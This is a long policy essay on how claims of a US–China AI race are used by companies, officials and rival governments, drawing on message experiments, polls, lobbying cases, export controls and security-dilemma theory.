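In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether such news would encourage people to do more. They gave 431 participants an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves, felt less distress about it, and were less motivated to help cut emissions than those who read the pessimistic one. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more capable of making a difference, although advocates of hopeful messages had predicted it would.

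Hornsey and Fielding call this complacency, and a confident statement about AI safety might have the same kind of effect. But the two groups may have differed because good news relaxed one or because bad news alarmed the other, and only a comparison with the neutral message can distinguish these explanations. If the bad news caused most of the difference, the result would show that alarm motivates people, not that reassurance makes them stop trying.

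A single experiment on a single message is weak evidence. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues ran five replication studies with 3,216 participants and found limited evidence that three highly cited kinds of climate message persuade people (*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*).

The effect of hope may depend on its source. People who are hopeful about climate change because they see something they can do tend to be more engaged with it, while those who are hopeful because they think the problem is exaggerated tend to be less engaged. In AI governance, the message "The companies have the risks under control" reassures people without giving them anything to do. "The new inspection rules are working, and Parliament votes on renewing them in May" is also good news, but it makes clear that the result still depends on somebody's effort. Reassurance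 might lead individuals to relax, but institutions may respond differently because budgets and legal duties also govern what they do.

### Messages about AI

An American experiment directly tested good and bad news about AI, though the news concerned energy, not safety. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 people to a control group or to one of four short texts. Two described how AI can save energy, and two described how much electricity it uses. In each pair, one text came from a scientist and the other from a journalist.

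On a scale from −100 to 100, the good news raised people's belief that AI helps the environment by 20.5 points, and the bad news lowered it by 29.4. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, which averaged about 42 in the control group, changed much less. The bad news raised it by 5.4 points. The good news lowered it by 4.2 points, but this was not statistically significant at the 5% level (one-sided p = 0.069). The journalist's version of the good news alone produced a significant fall, of 6 points.

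Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but these numbers don't justify so firm a claim. The result for the journalist's text doesn't settle whether they did, because the messenger made little difference to most of the outcomes measured. The evidence that bad news raises support for regulation is somewhat stronger.

Support for regulation moved in both directions, about a fifth as far as belief did. If reassurance about AI safety worked the same way, a large change in how people see AI would produce only a small change in their support for regulation. Support can move further for policies more closely related to the message. The good news, which was about energy saving in buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points.

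On the race claim, the best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people also read one of three short news articles:

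- A senior national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

People then judged two statements, one calling for more investment in military AI even if this worsened the race, and the other for cooperation with China even if the United States lost some advantages. The official's article and Hawking's had little effect on their answers. Musk's warning reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 percent, according to the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, although Zhang and Dafoe call the decrease slight in their summary. Readers of Musk's warning were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as incompatible. Across the whole sample, though, answers to the two statements were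 almost unrelated, and 29 percent of those who agreed with cooperation also agreed with more military investment.

The success of one message is weak evidence, because three articles and two statements allow six comparisons, and one of them could show an effect by chance. Hawking's article also warned of catastrophic war, but it had no clear effect. The experiment also could not show what the race claim itself does, because even the control group had read that a race was beginning. The official's article may have failed to move people partly because they had already heard its main point.

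Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on particular AI problems. The average estimates ranged from 40 percent, for preventing surveillance that violates privacy, to 48 percent, for keeping AI systems in line with human values. On average, the public did not consider cooperation hopeless at that time.

None of these experiments tested whether telling people that AI is inevitable changes their behaviour. The case that telling people this makes them give up therefore rests on analogies with fees, speed limits and the climate. Those analogies suggest that the effects are modest and can go in either direction.

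### What Americans say about leading and about rules

Polls instead measure what people want when nobody is trying to change their minds. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 3,488 people, 43 percent of American adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. Among people aged 65 or over, 56 percent gave one of the two strongest answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

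RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) sounds much more emphatic than Pew's survey. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. But a 6 is just above the midpoint, and Pew's total rises to 77 percent when it includes people who answered "somewhat important". The two surveys may have found similar opinions but used different thresholds for counting an answer as "important".

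Neither question mentioned anything people might have to give up to lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a poll that did. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, even if that might mean ceding the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, including when the question mentioned China. The company's March 2025 poll had found majorities for stricter rules, for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's progress.

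These answers are compatible because a person can want both to lead and to have safe products, and will say yes to each when asked separately. A forced choice reveals which matters more, but its wording also influences the answer. "Potentially" losing a lead sounds less serious than losing it, and "stricter rules" could mean anything from a label on chatbots to a limit on training new models. People might answer differently if asked whether they would accept Chinese military superiority in exchange for one particular law.

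*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) used a method that depends less on a single question. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked the one they preferred from each pair. Each proposal combined a goal (innovation or safety), a regulator (government or the companies themselves) and a level (national or international). These features varied at random, so the choices show how much each one mattered. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features.

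Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the difference was not statistically significant. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. The publics of the two leading AI powers were therefore the least enthusiastic about an agreement that would have to bind both countries. The choices measured what people wanted, so they do not show whether people expected such an agreement to fail.

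RAND concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race that the country must win. Lundgren and Tallberg concluded that American policy, which emphasizes innovation and the market, fits poorly with what Americans want. Both conclusions can be right, because RAND asked about the goal of leading in AI, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked about the rules for it.

Many people also seem to hear the race claim in a way that those who use it may not intend. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans think China is already more advanced in AI, 12 percent think the United States is, and a third are not sure. Someone who believes that China is ahead thinks America has already lost the lead that regulation is said to threaten, but the warning could still persuade them that the country must hurry to catch up.

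### Whose beliefs matter most

Even a large change in public opinion might barely affect the prospects of an AI treaty. Few voters choose a candidate for their AI policy, and governments can ignore preferences that don't affect how people vote. Officials negotiate treaties, and company executives decide how fast to train new models. In the assurance game, a race begins when these people lose confidence in the other side, and a few dozen of them could lose it without any change in public opinion.

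There is little reason to assume that policymakers respond to these messages as the public does. The students in the tuition experiment could not set their own fees, so they could do little except change how they felt. A minister who hears that AI cannot be governed can commission a study, call a counterpart abroad or draft a bill, and so may find out whether the claim is true. But the minister also has more to gain from believing the claim if it excuses a decision that is convenient for other reasons.

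Lundgren and Tallberg's findings hint at how people with power over AI may differ from the public. Respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. But they preferred government control to company control more strongly, so they were not simply more hostile to regulation. These respondents were well-off members of the public, though, not people with power over AI.

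Officials' beliefs about the public can still affect policy, which is one reason companies run lobbying campaigns aimed at voters. A legislator who reads only that 72 percent of Americans rate AI leadership at 6 or higher may expect voters to punish support for a bill to limit AI, while one who reads the Change Research poll may expect voters to be thankful for it. If the first legislator drops the bill, the belief that voters would never accept it will go untested.

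## How companies use the claim that AI cannot be slowed

Technology companies often warn officials that American rules on AI would let China win. If officials repeat the warning and then drop a rule or grant money, the companies may have persuaded them, but the officials may also have believed it already or wanted the same policy for other reasons.

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, is the most detailed attempt to trace the process. It examines how the industry has used the race claim to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. One of the four drew on the work for an article in Transformer covering the period from 2017, when China published its national AI plan, to the spring of 2026. The article presents advertisements, congressional testimony, policy submissions and donations alongside government decisions. Such evidence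 can show that a company made an argument and stood to gain from it, but not what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned China.

Lobbyists' own accounts come closer to showing influence. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who start out favouring AI regulation change their position when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. But his firm invests in AI companies, and lobbyists tend to believe that their arguments work. Officials can also be sceptical. According to Transformer, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, sought billions of dollars from the American government in 2017 by warning intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", but one official concluded that this was a sales pitch.

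### Facebook in 2018 and California in 2024

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. He argued against restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition, saying that American companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors" that had different rules. Notes prepared for the hearing, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), included the answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, in case a senator proposed it.

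Congress passed no general privacy law afterwards, but it had also failed to pass one before, partly because its members disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. Despite Facebook's argument, the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019 and sued the next year to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

California's SB 1047 would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. During the 2024 campaign against the bill, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislators passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. His main stated objection, which was unrelated to China, was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in risky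 settings. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety practices.

### OpenAI and the AI Action Plan

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. It asked for faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright limits on training data and a voluntary partnership with the federal government. It also warned that state laws could harm competitiveness and national security. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the document and invoked it in every proposal.

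The plan, published in July, opened with the statement that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster building, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to regulate. Much of OpenAI's list has a counterpart in the plan, but the plan did not address copyright.

This resemblance is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The administration used the language of dominance first, and a company that wants something from a government has good reason to describe it in the government's own terms. In January, two months before OpenAI wrote, Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Google quoted the phrase with approval in its own submission, where it asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

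Officials sometimes made the argument only after the decision it supported. Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and he repealed it on his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model proved Trump right, but it came too late to have influenced the repeal. Democrats also made the comparison with China. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that within days the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was repeating the description of DeepSeek's release as AI's "Sputnik moment".

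The race claim has also failed in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters of the moratorium warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### Contracts and campaign money

Some companies that invoke China sell to the government. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was far outspending the United States on AI, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir has argued that either America or its adversaries will own the technology. Scale received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. But the military had its own reasons for wanting AI, and Transformer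 does not compare these companies with contractors that did not invoke China.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two more super PACs, one of them for California. The money makes it harder to judge how much the China argument influences legislators, because a legislator who finds it unconvincing may still abandon a bill to avoid facing a well-funded opponent.

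### The executive order of May 2026

On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order the following afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that would have let developers choose to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to their most capable models, so that those given access could find and fix security weaknesses before the public release. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

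Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly relayed concerns that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), though PYMNTS reports that Musk denied pressing for the delay. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

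In this case the same argument went from an adviser to the president and then to the press within a day, but it may not have decided the matter. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he needed no persuading, though he may have welcomed a more respectable reason to give in public. The industry was also divided. OpenAI reportedly supported the order, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

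On June 2 Trump signed a version of the order after all, without a ceremony. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that reviews remained voluntary but could last only 30 days. Companies had understood that the earlier version allowed up to 90. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all welcomed the new order. The objectors may have won a shorter review, but they did not stop the order. The rivalry with China was no less intense on June 2 than on May 21, so it cannot by itself explain both decisions.

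### Opposite requests about chips

Companies draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between America and China about whether to restrict exports of the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for tighter controls, warning that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which designs the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". An industry association whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed strengthening the controls.

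Each company's position suits its interests, since export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic. But the positions also fit different beliefs about AI. If AGI is close and will give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, denying China chips for a few years could decide who gets that advantage. If AI is more like electricity, widely useful but not decisive in any one area, it may matter more that other countries build on American products. Sacks takes the second view and would rather see Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own.

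An official therefore can't tell from "We must beat China" which policy to choose, and American policy has gone both ways. The Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the consensus behind them had collapsed by October 2025, partly because technology companies wanted profits abroad and partly because the controls seemed to have spurred Chinese innovation. The Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

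Some of the people behind the 2022 controls had no chips or models to sell. Transformer traces the controls partly to officials who had come from research on catastrophic risk and from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank. The think tank's funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with such risks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

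### Can a rule be both useless and ruinous?

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted two centuries of arguments against reform into three theses. The perversity thesis is that a reform will have the opposite of its intended effect, the futility thesis is that it will change nothing, and the jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger something valuable that people already have. Hirschman took examples of futility from the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, who expected a small elite to go on ruling however many people could vote. He noticed that opponents of reform often combine the theses even where they conflict.

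The combination also appears in AI policy. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 people who testified came from the technology industry. Leach found that participants portrayed alternative approaches to governing AI as anything from "infeasible" to "anti-American". Calling an approach infeasible is a claim of futility, while calling it anti-American suggests that it would harm the country.

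The claims that a rule would have no effect and that it would make American companies fall behind China appear to contradict each other, because a rule that makes companies fall behind has slowed them down. A careful lobbyist can reconcile the claims by applying the first to the world and the second to the United States. On this argument, the rule would be futile for the world because China would build the dangerous system anyway, and harmful to the United States because China would build it first.

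That position is consistent, but it holds only if China would keep going whatever America does and is close enough to overtake America during the delay a rule would cause. Whether China is close enough depends on the length of that delay. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. A test that takes a few weeks is unlikely to erase that lead, though a ban on training new models for several years might. Computing power is also only part of the contest, as DeepSeek showed by building a strong model with comparatively little of it.

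Which rival a company is worried about also matters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critique that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If so, one American law could slow all the leaders at once, and none of them would lose its place to another. A company that says "if we slow down, they will not" about an American competitor is giving a reason for regulation, because it cannot safely slow down alone, although the same claim about a Chinese competitor sounds like a reason against regulation.

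Hirschman found that reformers had their own version of the futility argument, claiming that history was on their side and that resistance was pointless. Companies that present AGI as inevitable have also borrowed this argument, and use it to resist reform.

### Abiri on the "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing for security, and asks whether deregulation helps them. Abiri calls the belief that it does the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it.

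The first assumption is that moving faster gives a country a durable lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that drops oversight to move faster gives up lasting benefits for a short-lived lead. The second is that rules greatly slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The last is that speed adds more to national security than oversight does. Abiri thinks oversight adds more, because unregulated AI could supply adversaries with tools for disinformation and biological weapons, and a race to AGI could end with systems that nobody controls. When each country deregulates for fear of the others, all of them become less safe, which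 Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

The shrinking gap makes a lead less valuable, as Abiri says, but it also makes a lead easier to lose, so a lobbyist could cite the same figures to argue that America can't risk even a short delay. Abiri's conclusion therefore depends on whether a lead of a few months could become permanent.

Abiri's evidence that capabilities spread quickly is also a problem for rules made by one country. If a Chinese company can soon match an American model and publish it for anyone to download, American safeguards against biological weapons will protect Americans only for a while. This is a good reason to want rules that bind both countries, but the American rules are still worth keeping in the meantime, since even a temporary delay gives governments time to prepare. The evidence on drag is also somewhat indirect, because it comes from factories that must cut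 their emissions, which are very different from companies that train AI models.

### What talk of AGI does for the companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, focuses instead on the claim that somebody will inevitably build AGI soon. The institute argues that this claim gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm existing AI does, as though the race would continue whatever they did. It says the claim also keeps investors paying for data centres, which entrenches the few companies that already control the computing power and data.

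The institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed concern about AI's effect on the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. He argued that society should therefore expand data centres and let AGI solve the problem. Anyone who accepts this argument has less reason to try to coordinate, and in the meantime AI companies get the electricity for their data centres.

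The institute also cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme did not achieve its own goals. Fear of a foreign rival can thus lead governments to fund technology that doesn't materialise, although one failed programme is weak evidence about the prospects of today's AI, which already works well enough for companies to sell.

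Some of the critique has held up poorly. In 2025, the institute described AI models as shallow and cited a survey in which 76 percent of researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them. But the argument about who benefits does not depend on AI being weak, because the more powerful AI becomes, the more its makers stand to gain if governments leave them alone.

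### Sincere speakers and real costs

The Transformer article grants that some people who warn about China are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Belief is hard to separate from financial interest, as the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner shows. After publishing an essay in 2024 on the need to stay ahead of China, he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The essay can be read as an advertisement for the fund, but someone who believed the essay would also invest this way.

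A company may be right that AI cannot be slowed even if it makes the claim cynically. Whether export controls push China to develop its own chips depends on Chinese factories, not on Nvidia's interest in selling chips. Critics also suspect self-interest in company leaders' 2026 calls to slow AI development, so anyone who rejects warnings against slowing down because of the speaker's motives would have to reject those calls too.

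Companies' motives affect which claims officials hear. A company will pay to publicise a true argument that helps it, but not an equally true one that doesn't. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported that the "beat China" message was coming largely from inside the industry. An official who hears it from five companies does not have five independent pieces of evidence, and would learn more from a company that argued against its own commercial interest.

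Some rules do put companies at a competitive disadvantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order that Trump postponed, but they acknowledge that a company that submits to a 90-day review releases its model later than one that does not. They also doubt that the government has enough staff for the reviews, because companies had recently released six models in three months. Officials who choose which "trusted partners" get early access could also favour some businesses over others.

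Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*, reports that a harsher export restriction soon forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks, after which it received only limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. Kitson, whose report relies on CNBC, warns that such measures may help Chinese companies. Two weeks is a real loss to a company whose competitors release new models every few months. Whether China gains depends on how far behind its developers are and on where Anthropic's customers go, and some would probably go to other American companies.

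## How governments use the race claim and how rivals respond

Governments make the race claim too, and a rival has more reason to listen to them than to lobbyists, because a president who declares a race also commands the armed forces and sets the rules on chip exports. If the rival takes the declaration as a threat and speeds up, the president can cite that as proof that the race was real all along.

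### The security dilemma

Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the standard account, and one of its examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade. Other governments had to plan for what the fleet could do, because no higher authority would protect them and British intentions might change. If they built ships in response, Britain would feel less safe and build more. Both sides could end up poorer and no safer, even though neither wanted to attack.

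Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

AI may come close to that case. Matthew Rendall and two co-authors point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a government can count a rival's planes and missiles but has no good way to measure its AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them. It is less clear that AI favours attackers. Some analysts fear that it could locate the submarines and mobile launchers that a nuclear power relies on to strike back, but the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such a search.

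Words can set off the same process before anyone has built anything:

1. Officials in one country declare a race, perhaps to win funding or defeat a bill.
2. The rival's leaders cannot see those motives, so they take the declaration as a statement of intent.
3. Hawks in the rival's government, who wanted to go faster anyway, gain influence over colleagues who urge caution.
4. The rival speeds up, and officials in the first country conclude that they were right.

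That conclusion involves a mistake that Jervis described in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders know that they mean no harm and assume that the other side knows it too, so they can explain a hostile reaction only by hostile aims. But Jervis wrote that war can also start because an aggressive state thinks its opponent is weak. Reassurance helps in the first case but is dangerous in the second, so whether tough American talk about AI does harm depends partly on what China wants.

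### What American leaders have said and done

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the race for dominance official policy. By September 2026 the race claim had become the standard answer to people who wanted to slow down.

Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow their progress for the sake of safety, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. President Trump replied on September 13. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Trump compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" who imagined things that would not happen. Trump said that America was leading China and that whoever wins the AI race "wins", though he also spoke of putting guardrails in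 place.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the same day that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that two days later Johnson said there could be no moratorium without losing the edge to China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted to hold the companies accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead.

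Amodei's proposal also relied on the race claim. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A six-month lead would allow at most six months of extra caution, and a lead of a few weeks almost none. Trump and Amodei disagreed about whether to slow down, but both treated China's progress as the limit on how much America could do alone.

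American policy has been less consistent than the speeches. Washington has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, which Rendall and his co-authors take as a sign that it has not always acted as if it were in a race. A government determined to win above all else would hardly sell such chips to its rival. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power.

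### What the claim does for Washington

The race claim helps officials get money. President Roosevelt backed the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and a commission that calls for another Manhattan Project is asking for spending on that scale. "China will get there first" is a more urgent reason to spend now than the promise of better medicines.

The race claim also supports export controls and gives Washington a reason to press allies to adopt its policies. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), traces the controls partly to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who linked advanced computing to national security in autumn 2022. The rules applied beyond American borders. Triolo writes that they drew in Japan and the Netherlands, which make equipment that chip factories need, against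 their will. The Action Plan later called for allies to adopt American controls and buy American AI.

Finally, governments use the race claim to justify staying out of treaties. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. A treaty that froze everyone in place would preserve the American lead, which is why some Chinese commentators distrust American proposals to slow down. Opposing such a treaty therefore makes sense for Washington only if it expects China to sign and then cheat, or if it values the freedom to pull further ahead.

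Officials would have all these reasons to talk about a race even if China were not in one.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The best-known argument against the race claim is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). The essay is about one kind of race, in which the winner reaches superintelligence first and uses it to gain lasting dominance over the world. Aschenbrenner makes much the same assumptions as this scenario does. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a lead in AI may plausibly become permanent at some point, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes.

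Ó hÉigeartaigh does not dismiss the prize that the race is said to offer, but considers the claim that China is already competing for it a fiction "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with a Chinese strategy that prioritizes long-term development.

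Rendall and colleagues reached a similar but more guarded conclusion in October 2026. They find it "far from clear" that America and China are racing. China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They warn that China might still feel compelled to race if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread.

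A government with a secret superintelligence programme would also avoid discussing it in public, but such a programme would be hard to hide completely because it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Bessent has said that Chinese companies placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under American licences. A country racing to build superintelligence would presumably want every good chip it could get. But Bessent explained the low orders by saying that China is trying to build its own chip industry, and a country preparing for a long contest might well accept weaker chips now so that it doesn't depend on foreign ones later.

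Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to build AGI. The chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has called AGI the company's primary objective. A company's ambition is not a government's, but in the United States, too, private companies rather than the state are trying to build superintelligence. Anyone who thinks the United States is racing because of OpenAI's aims has to give some weight to Alibaba's.

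In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party published its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. They called for spreading AI throughout the economy and for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies, including chips. Meeting those goals would make China richer and harder to coerce. It would also help China build superintelligence if the state later decided to, but the goals don't amount to such a decision.

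Chinese models are also good. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Qi also cites a JPMorgan analysis, which found that two free-to-download Chinese models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the best American models. This is strong evidence that China can compete but weak evidence that it intends to take the lead, because a country can stay just behind the leader without aiming to overtake it.

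In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026), of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, disagrees with the sceptics. Späth argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for other countries, and helps to decide which of the two will dominate the world. But Späth also finds that freely available models keep catching up with the best ones within months. As long as that continues, coming first brings an advantage of only a few months. Späth's claim therefore depends on the leaders finding a way to stop others from copying them, which they are now trying to do.

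On this evidence, China is competing hard in AI and wants to stop depending on American chips, but it has shown no public sign of a state drive to reach superintelligence first. That undermines the more alarming speeches. It weakens the basic race claim, "if we slow down, they will not", less, because China could catch up by continuing as it is. How quickly is uncertain. Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from if the Americans slowed down.

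### How China presents cooperation

Chinese officials describe their country as the side that wants to cooperate. On September 14, the day after Trump's remarks, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hold back sound global governance of AI. In July, at the first session of a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, China's ambassador in Geneva had presented China as helping other countries share in AI's benefits.

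This language suits Chinese interests. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages or holding back other countries. By that definition, export controls are the opposite of cooperation, and a cooperative America would sell China its best chips. The talk of sharing benefits also appeals to developing countries, whose votes count in the United Nations. The offer can still be sincere, because a country that is behind has good reason to fear a rival's superintelligence and therefore to want limits on it.

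Chinese commentators were suspicious of the American calls for a slowdown. The experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times thought that Amodei, who wanted to slow down, and Johnson, who did not, both wanted to contain China, so they saw no real conflict between the two. "No company will actually slow down," said Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who thought American companies wanted others to slow down while they themselves kept going.

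This is the race claim made from China's side. If Ma is right, China would be foolish to slow down in return for an American promise, just as Johnson thinks America would be foolish to rely on Chinese restraint. Ma had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei had also asked for stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. A proposal meant to make everyone safer looked from Beijing like an attempt to keep China behind, much as Jervis would have predicted. Still, quotations in a state newspaper show what the government is willing to publish, and China's leaders may privately disagree.

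### Separating words from export controls

Triolo wrote in 2025 that the idea of an AI arms race now appeared to be a "self-fulfilling prophecy", and pointed to the rise of DeepSeek and to efforts by Huawei, a Chinese technology company, to rebuild China's chip supply chain. But Huawei also had a practical reason for those efforts, because a company that cannot buy chips has to make them or do without, whatever the American president says about racing. China's bans on exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, which Triolo describes as retaliation, were also a response to American measures.

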